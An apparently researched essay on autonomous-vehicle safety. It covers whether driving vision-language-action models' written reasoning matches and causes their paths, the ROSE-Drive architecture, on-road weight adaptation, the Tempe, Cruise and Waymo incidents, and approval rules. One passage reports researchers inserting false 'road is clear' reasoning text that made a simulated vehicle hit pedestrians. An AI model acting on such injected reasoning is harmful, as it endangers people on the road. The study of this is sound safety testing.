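Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, each a sentence paired with a path. They counted a sentence as reliable if the scene supported it, the proposed manoeuvre was safe and the reasoning was coherent. Fifty sentences failed, 43 of them because they misdescribed the scene. For example, one cited a vehicle as directly ahead when it was in the next lane. Sentences about keeping to the lane were reliable more often (61 of 75) than those about changing lanes (16 of 42) or yielding (3 of 8).

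Of the 100 reliable sentences, 26 came with a path that did not match the sentence. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Nine unsafe paths is a small sample, but the difference is large, so a mismatch is a useful warning. It is not enough by itself to decide whether to stop, because even a perfect mismatch detector would have missed two of the nine unsafe paths and flagged 19 safe ones.

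The researchers' automatic monitors, which each used a language model to judge whether sentence and path agreed, were imperfect. Given only the path's coordinates, they had F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.62. (The F1 score combines the share of mismatches caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, and 1 is perfect.) With the path's position relative to the lanes, they scored 0.65 to 0.82. Lane position matters because a vehicle following a bend to the left can look, from the coordinates alone, as if it were changing lanes.

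The same problem may affect a more striking result. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) collected cases in which a model's text announced a move to the left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA, another vision-language-action model, matched its text in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5 matched in only 71 of 155, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

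The experiment apparently measured sideways position without reference to the lane, so some of the 84 mismatches could be correct manoeuvres. For example, a vehicle that edges left around a truck on a road bending right can end up to the right of its original heading. AutoVLA's left and right paths also ended a median of 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were full turns, whose direction is easy to determine. Yu, Feng and Elbaum judged each case by hand, so their figure of 26% is probably a better estimate of how often Alpamayo's path departs from its text, though they chose their scenes for variety and not to represent ordinary driving.

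### Whether the text causes the path

The text and the path can agree without one causing the other, since both may respond to the same images. To test for causation, researchers replace the text, keep everything else the same and see whether the path changes.

Manalu and colleagues did this with four models. The first two columns of numbers below show how far the path moved on average, in metres, beyond the effect of rephrasing the text. The last column shows how far it moved when they blanked the cameras.

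| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision in the text changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, having some text mattered more than what the text meant. For Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the text had no more effect than rephrasing it, so correct text seems to add little that the images don't already provide. But a wrong decision in the text moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and its end point by 2.1 metres.

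Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling as weak because 0.64 metres is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is a poor measure of safety, because a vehicle without cameras can be expected to drive very differently. A difference of 0.64 metres can be enough to make a vehicle hit a cyclist it would otherwise have passed.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran similar tests at Uber in the Carla simulator. ORION's text and driving agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance. But shuffling the words of the text had almost no effect on the driving. When the researchers inserted a text that had made ORION slow down, it shortened the predicted path in 81.9% of steps, and the shuffled version did so in 81.4%. Repeating the word "depicts" had a stronger effect than either. Someone who checked only for agreement would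 have wrongly concluded that ORION's text caused its driving.

Alpamayo 1.5's driving matched its text less often, but it did change with the text's meaning. When the inserted text mentioned a car but the road was empty, the vehicle had travelled 20 metres less after 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. The researchers then put real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. The vehicle stopped every time when the model used its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four, but it always stopped for a car blocking the lane.

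Alpamayo was trained on real video, so Carla's simulated images differ from its training data and probably weaken the influence of its cameras. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper bounds. The crashes still show why engineers should not aim for the closest possible link between text and path. In a model that follows its text closely, an error in the text can cause a crash, and 43 of the 150 sentences that Yu, Feng and Elbaum examined misdescribed the scene.

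### ROSE-Drive

ROSE-Drive keeps an explicit model alongside the network. Huang and colleagues connect a finished driving network to a set of conventional routines, which they call skills, and the system decides on the road which of them to combine. It works as follows:

1. Perception software maintains a list of tracked objects, with the time and validity of each observation.
2. Every quarter of a second, a small vision-language model proposes tasks, such as passing an obstacle or joining a stream of traffic.
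3. The system links each proposal to observed objects and checks whether a suitable skill is available.
4. It then assigns each task the controls it needs. For example, the driving network can keep steering while a skill sets the speed.
5. A safety filter checks the combined command and can make the vehicle slow down or brake.
6. When a task that involves other traffic is complete, the driving network takes over on trial for up to two seconds, and the skill resumes control if the trial goes badly.

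Each skill has a contract that defines when it applies, what it controls and when it is finished. Engineers can test the skills and the network before release, but the vehicle combines them anew for each manoeuvre. As with the conditional certificates for trucks, the safety of a new combination depends on how well the contracts describe the parts.

Huang and colleagues compared versions of the system on 62 simulated routes, using AutoMoT, a 2026 vision-language-action model, as the driving network. Of these routes, 44 each covered a different type of traffic situation, and the other 18 were difficult ones on which AutoMoT did badly. The table gives the number of successes, calculated from the published percentages.

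| Version | All 62 | One per type (44) | Difficult (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ROSE-Drive | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| AutoMoT alone | 39 | 32 | 7 |
| AutoMoT with perception and safety filter | 41 | 32 | 9 |
| Decision trees choose the tasks | 50 | 37 | 13 |
| Rule-based planner replaces AutoMoT | 27 | 21 | 6 |
| Skills take over the whole vehicle | 41 | 32 | 9 |

The safety filter alone raised the number of successes only from 39 to 41. A filter can reject a bad command, but it can't find a way around a parked car or pick a gap in traffic. In one merge, AutoMoT commanded full braking although its steering was usable. A filter would not override a command that keeps the vehicle stopped, but ROSE-Drive kept the steering and took the speed from a skill.

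But AutoMoT with the filter also had 17 collisions with other vehicles, on 16 of the routes. This filter is much weaker than Pek and Althoff's check, which allows for everything other road users could lawfully do. The experiment is good evidence that filtering doesn't supply missing driving skills, but it isn't good evidence that a verified check would let so many collisions through. Such a check would probably have turned many of these collisions into long waits, which would not count as successes either.

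The difference between 39 and 60 also overstates what ROSE-Drive adds, because the researchers picked the 18 difficult routes because AutoMoT did poorly on them. On all 220 routes of the same benchmark, successes rose from 166 to 204. The whole gain came from 82 routes that the researchers had used while developing the system. On the other 138, each version succeeded 129 times.

Results on new routes are more encouraging. On a second set of 220 routes, the system raised AutoMoT's successes from 146 to 195 before the researchers revised anything for those routes. This shows that the skills carry over to new layouts, though only within the same 44 types of situation and the same simulator. The 62-route comparison used only one run per version. The experiments also don't show how the system copes with real sensors or with people who react to it, and they can't be used to estimate a crash rate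 on real roads because developers chose the mix of situations.

### Networks that change while driving

ROSE-Drive's networks keep the same weights on the road. AI-based programming tools revise its skills between versions, so each version can be tested like any other update. A world model's latent state changes constantly, but the network that computes it stays the same, so evidence from before release still applies to that network. If the vehicle adjusts the network's weights, that evidence no longer applies.

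Such a vehicle could predict where a car will be in three seconds, wait to see where it goes, and then correct the weights θ:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × gradient of the prediction error

The gradient gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the correction. The network can adjust to local driving habits without human labels. But after a thousand corrections, nobody has tested the resulting model builder, and two vehicles that left the factory identical may have different model builders.

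An estimate that is accurate in one district can also be dangerous in another. Suppose a builder starts with an estimate of 0.05 for a cyclist behind a parked van, as if it had recorded 5 cyclists behind 100 vans. The vehicle then passes 400 vans in an industrial area with no cyclist behind any of them, so the estimate falls to 5/500, or 0.01. In the left turn from the first section, the probability of a conflict falls from 0.0595 to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199, just below the ceiling of 0.02. An immediate turn is now allowed and has the lowest cost, so when the vehicle returns to the city centre, it turns without first creeping forward to look.

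Engineers can limit how much adaptation changes. Suppose only the last layer adapts, and it calculates a position by multiplying its weights W by the activations h. A change ΔW then moves the position by at most

‖ΔW‖ × ‖h‖

where the bars stand for the size of each set of numbers. If ‖h‖ never exceeds 50 and the software keeps ‖ΔW‖ below 0.01 from the released weights, no predicted position moves by more than half a metre. Engineers can add that half metre to the error limit e before release. In return, the network can't correct any error larger than half a metre, and the method gives no such simple limit if earlier layers adapt too.

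Alternatively, the vehicle can collect corrections but not use them until the changed network has passed the manufacturer's tests. This makes adaptation an ordinary software update, which is slower. The trusted check that approves plans should stay fixed in any case, along with the perception software it relies on, because its proof doesn't cover detectors that change on the road.

### Rare situations

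Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, agree with Bozga and Sifakis that modular software loses information, and add that fixed rules fail in unusual or ambiguous situations. A network with general knowledge might slow the car when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may follow. In the left turn, it could treat the oncoming driver's slowing as a sign of a hidden cyclist, even if no engineer had thought of that connection. These are advantages over a model that drops hypotheses from a fixed list.

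The ROSE-Drive experiment provides some support for this. Successes fell from 60 to 50 when decision trees chose the tasks instead of the vision-language model, and to 27 when a rule-based planner replaced AutoMoT, though that planner used a fairly simple search. PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that receives the true state of the simulated scene, succeeded on 92.3% of the 220 routes, about as often as the full ROSE-Drive (92.7%). Rules can do very well in these situations when they are given a correct explicit model, so the main difficulty is obtaining that model.

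Learned driving has also done worse in situations where its supporters expect it to help. On Fail2Drive's altered routes, AutoMoT's success rate fell from 73% to 55%, and the rate for SimLingo, another vision-language-action model, fell from 79% to 55%. With ROSE-Drive's object list and skills, the two models reached 87% and 89% on those routes, although the researchers had used part of the benchmark for development.

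Training a language model to drive may weaken the general knowledge it was chosen for. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene affect the vehicle's driving and what would happen if those things changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general models they were built on. Models that answered better did not tend to predict better paths, but a comparison of at most 13 models could reveal only a strong relationship. The questions cover only visible things, so they don't test whether a model would consider a cyclist it can't detect.

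Reasoning also takes time. SimLingo with written reasoning took a median of 521 milliseconds per decision on a powerful graphics card. A vehicle at 13 metres per second travels 6.8 metres in that time. ROSE-Drive reduced the median to 103 milliseconds by reusing earlier results, but the slowest tenth of decisions took 840 milliseconds or more.

A vehicle can combine a learned planner with an explicit object list, as long as separate perception software produces the list and a trusted check compares the planner's decisions with it. If the network slows down because a child might follow a ball into the road, the plan passes even if no child is on the list. But the check can reject a plan to proceed when the network has missed a cyclist that the separate software detected.

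## What experience after release shows, and what approval rules require

After a crash, investigators can compare the model that guided the vehicle with what was on the road. They get the model from the vehicle's recordings and use camera footage, witness accounts and physical traces to find where it was wrong. Few such comparisons are public, and the most detailed one involves a test vehicle with an operator on board.

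### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The operator was looking down towards her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

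| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
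| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, and the car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The error came from how the software predicted movement. It used an object's earlier positions and its class, which supplied a typical goal such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was walking across the road, and started again by assuming that she was standing still or following the lane. It could have predicted a crossing from her measured speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

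With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around the woman on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay, called action suppression, because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no sound alerted the operator when it began. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It was designed not to use maximum braking just to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

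Both the model and the decision rule contributed to the crash. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second squared per second. From the car's speed of 19.9 metres per second, stopping within those limits takes about 42 metres. By the recorded speeds, the car was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that the pedestrian would move along the next lane. With a correct prediction at that point, the car could have stopped in time, even within those limits.

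At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 22 metres from the woman, but the police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Full braking after a delay of 0.3 seconds would have cut the impact speed to just under 20 miles per hour and given the woman a little longer to get clear.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever that software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. The results still support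 the case for a separate, simpler check. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety.

Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if no pass had included a similar encounter, that would show only that such encounters occur in fewer than one pass in about 17,000, at 95% confidence. A short test on a closed track, with somebody pushing a dummy and a bicycle across the road, would probably have exposed the flaw. Engineers could have run an even easier test by replaying a recording of any moving object, changing its class halfway through, and checking whether the system still predicted its movement. To devise that test, they needed to know only that classifications sometimes switch, and did not have to anticipate a woman with a bicycle.

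A residual test on the road might also have worked, because the software repeatedly predicted that an object would stay still and then detected it somewhere else. But the software had discarded the positions that such a test needs.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate safety culture. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that its revised software would have recognised the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. The claim is plausible, because the revised software keeps an object's history when its class changes. But Uber had revised the software with this crash in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual objects.

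### The pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

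Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded in January 2024 that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The software was programmed to respond to a side impact by moving out of traffic. One camera showed the woman's legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. In the vehicle's model, therefore, something had struck its side and the way to the kerb was clear. Pulling over was a sensible decision given that model, and a check that used the same model would have approved it.

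This fallback was itself dangerous. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that some sort of impact had happened and would have investigated before driving on.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 30 to 300 million miles, by the zero-failure formula, for a 95% chance of having at least one such collision, so road testing was unlikely to find the problem. A closed-track test with a dummy under the car could have found it, if somebody had thought of that test. Engineers could also have reached a safer design without imagining this accident, by asking what information the vehicle needs before it may move after any collision. One answer is that it should remain stopped until its software has accounted for whatever it hit.

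That rule can raise the risk of a second crash by leaving a stationary car in a live lane. After a minor scrape, this risk may outweigh the benefit. Cruise recalled its 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change their software so that they would stay put after certain collisions.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went out along major roads. Waymo's robotaxis mostly represented the dark signals correctly. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company explains that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a vehicle sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice before it goes. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and vehicles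 waited for answers on streets that were already congested. Mijares Torres (2025) describes videos of several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*.

The assumption that failed was about the staff and not about the junction. A vehicle that stops to ask relies on a quick answer, and how quickly it gets one depends on how many others are asking. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ a minute and staff can answer μ a minute. The average time from request to answer is

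1 / (μ − λ)

minutes, as long as λ is smaller than μ. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute (Waymo has not published the real figure). At 8 requests a minute the average is 30 seconds, and at 9.5 it is two minutes. At 12 a minute the backlog grows by two every minute, so after an hour 120 vehicles are waiting and the next one to ask waits about 12 minutes.

On an ordinary day, vehicles meet confusing junctions more or less independently, so the company can plan its staffing around the average number of requests for help. A power cut makes them all request help at the same time. The waiting vehicles then add to the congestion around the rest of the fleet. According to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each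 one as independent.

Waymo writes that the confirmation procedure had been effective in smaller outages. That record was misleading because waiting times rise slowly until the staff are nearly fully occupied, and then very fast. Waymo could have exposed the problem before the power cut with a load test that simulated its whole fleet with a third of the city's signals dark and counted the confirmation requests. The test would not have needed an accurate model of any one junction.

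Waymo eventually paused the service and told its vehicles to pull over and park. It has since begun to send vehicles information about regional outages so that they can cross "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks on a day when police officers are directing traffic by hand. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often staff had overruled the vehicles. If they did so in one crossing out of a thousand, 7,000 unchecked crossings would include about seven wrong decisions. This account comes from Waymo itself, and it omits that rate, the number of requests and the length of the delays.

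### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo's driverless fleet is also large enough for crash statistics, having driven more than 100 million miles by the company's own count in December 2025. In a paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared the fleet's crash rate over 56.7 million of those miles, driven up to January 2025, with estimates of how often human drivers crash in the same cities.

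For crashes between vehicles at junctions with any reported injury, the rate was 96% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). For all crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death, it was 85% lower (39% to 99%). The second interval is wide because such crashes are rare. Two serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 13, would give roughly this result.

These are strong results, and they avoid some of the difficulties of scenario tests because the other road users were real and reacted to the vehicles. However, the researchers work for the company they are assessing. Outsiders can check the crashes against reports that American regulators publish, but they depend on Waymo for the mileage. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, so the comparison for minor injuries needs a correction, and the result depends partly on how large that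 correction is. People rarely fail to report serious injuries, so the correction matters much less for them.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that driverless fleets have not driven far enough to establish how often they kill people. At the human rate that RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 34% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death.

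The comparison also uses average human drivers, including people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. About 30% of deaths on American roads involve a drunk driver. A fleet can therefore do better than the average driver but worse than a sober, attentive one, and regulators are adopting a standard closer to the sober, attentive driver.

A fleet's crash rate is very weak evidence about any single decision. If a fleet had 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and a defect like Cruise's then seriously injured one more person every 100 million miles, the fleet would still have 81% fewer, because human drivers have about 23 such crashes over that distance by the figures above. Nobody would notice the defect in the total, but engineers could find it in the recording of a single crash and repair it. The standstill in San Francisco would hardly affect the crash rate, because a stationary vehicle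 that nobody hits does not count as a crash.

A low crash rate does not show that the vehicles' models are accurate. In quiet traffic, a vehicle whose model ignores the possibility of a cyclist behind a van can turn left thousands of times before a cyclist is there. The rate also depends on the software, the remote staff, the chosen streets and the habits of local drivers, so it may not stay low once the company starts driving on motorways.

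### Monitoring after release

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can reduce the uncertainty of an open context but never eliminate it, whether or not a system uses machine learning. It concludes that manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles in use. Evidence that a development decision was wrong, making the risk higher than developers thought, should trigger a new assessment and an update, and in severe cases the grounding of the fleet. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* also treats field feedback as part of validation. Nolte and colleagues mention broader definitions of harm that include flawed interactions with emergency services. Under such a definition, a blocked street in a power cut is a safety problem even if nobody is hurt.

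Manufacturers can monitor the assumptions in their safety case with measures called safety performance indicators, and so learn of a problem long before enough crashes occur to reveal it. Before the Tempe crash, a useful indicator would have been how often a tracked object changed class several times in two seconds. Suppose the safety case claims that this happens at most once in 1,000 hours of driving. A hundred vehicles driving day and night should then record at most about 2.4 cases a day on average. If the true rate were ten times that limit, they would record about 24 on the first day, and the manufacturer would know that the claim was false.

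Engineers can also use recordings to check the model's probabilities, because a vehicle's sensors can show whether anybody was behind a parked van once the vehicle has passed it. Recordings of many vans can show the manufacturer where in the city the estimate of 0.05 was wrong. Engineers learn much less from cases where the fleet's sensors never detect a person, unless another vehicle or a witness reports them.

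Regulators depend on the manufacturer's honesty for most of this. Cruise's first crash report to the federal regulator left out that the robotaxi had dragged the woman, and the company later admitted filing a false report. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident.

### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

Nothing broke in the Tempe car, so its flaw falls under ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, which also covers foreseeable misuse. A companion standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed brake controller.

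ISO 21448 requires an argument about remaining risk before release. During operation, the developer also has to watch for hazards that the analysis missed and respond to them. A run-time monitor can be one of the measures that reduce a risk, in which case its effect needs evidence, as with any other measure.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for an autonomous product. It lists many topics that the argument must address, including machine learning, maintenance and interaction with people outside the vehicle. It doesn't prescribe a maximum crash rate or a set of road tests. The developer chooses the claims and has to support them, an independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete, and safety performance indicators show after release whether the claims still hold. This approach allows monitored assumptions like those Rushby proposes,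 but it also relies heavily on the assessor, who may miss the same problems as the developer. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

### The UN regulation

The vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe approved two sets of rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. One is UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU and Japan, recognise one another's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members also include the United States and China. It is a template from which each country chooses what to adopt.

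The June vote did not bring the UN Regulation into force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Manufacturers therefore cannot obtain approval under it before the end of January 2027.

Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that let the driver look away in some conditions but can ask the driver to take over. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts require the manufacturer to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must submit a safety case and operate a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk throughout the vehicle's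 life. The expected evidence includes simulation, track tests and road driving, and authorities audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After release, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports significant safety events.

Manufacturers must also show that their test methods, including simulation, are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This requirement addresses a weakness of simulated testing if authorities insist on comparisons with real driving.

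Sidley points out that the draft rules set no single performance figure for a vehicle to reach. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). That is probably the right choice for vehicles that build their models on the road, because a manufacturer could tune its software to any fixed list of tests. It also makes the quality of an approval depend heavily on the people who read the safety case, and an audit will not find much if the authority has two engineers for the job and the manufacturer has two hundred.

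The careful human driver is a useful standard for judging single decisions. For example, an investigator can ask whether such a driver would have moved off after a collision, as the Cruise vehicle did. The standard is less useful for fleets. In a power cut, many vehicles may ask the same office for advice at once and have to wait for an answer. Human drivers don't face this problem, so the standard gives little guidance on how a fleet should behave. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments that include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures.

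Draft guidance to the UN rules (listed by GlobalAutoRegs) uses safety performance indicators to monitor the driving system and a separate set of indicators to monitor the manufacturer's management. This distinction would have mattered at Uber, where the software had a flaw and the organisation lacked the procedures to find it. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomes the rules but regards them as the beginning of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

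### Rules in the EU, Britain, the United States and China

The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. According to its recitals, the rules cover the manufacturer's safety management system, the parameters of the traffic scenarios, and the criteria for judging the safety concept and the validation results, especially those from simulation. The manufacturer must also report specified data from vehicles in use. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN Regulation to its approval system soon after adoption.

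Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the government can investigate incidents and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government has planned to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027, and much of the detail depends on secondary legislation.

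American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a vehicle type before sale. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, require companies that test such systems on public roads to submit safety self-assessments. NHTSA (2020) repeats this recommendation in its reply. These assessments have remained voluntary at the federal level. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes, and it can order recalls. States such as California also require their own permits.

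NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for comments on the draft global regulation, including its technical merit and possible conflicts with existing standards. The United States is expected to consider adopting all or part of it, but can notify the UN that it will not. Until it decides, federal oversight rests mainly on what happens after release. Companies can therefore deploy without waiting for an authority to understand their software, but passengers and bystanders are the first people exposed to defects.

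China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a driver fails to take over when asked, the system must manoeuvre the vehicle into a state of minimum risk and be able to change lanes to do so. China's representative told a UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions. Detailed requirements are easier to verify than a general safety case, but they are more likely to omit an important situation.

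### Run-time checks as evidence

Under rules based on safety cases, a manufacturer can present a run-time check as part of its argument. The UN drafts, for example, require safe fallback strategies, and the manufacturer must support its claim that the fallback works. For a check like Pek and Althoff's, the evidence would include the proof, the perception system's measured error rates, and tests showing that the fallback takes over in time. As in Rushby's scheme, the assessor approves the method rather than individual verdicts, but the check's logs can later show how often it rejected a plan and whether its assumptions held.

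Those logs can be misleading if the check shares the planner's faulty model, as it could have in the Cruise accident. An assessor should therefore give more credit to a check with its own sensors and software, such as the emergency braking system that Uber switched off.

These procedures are poorly suited to vehicles whose networks keep learning on the road. Nolte and colleagues write that such systems pose an additional category of challenges. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for machine learning in road vehicles, states that retraining during operation can be subject to "other requirements".
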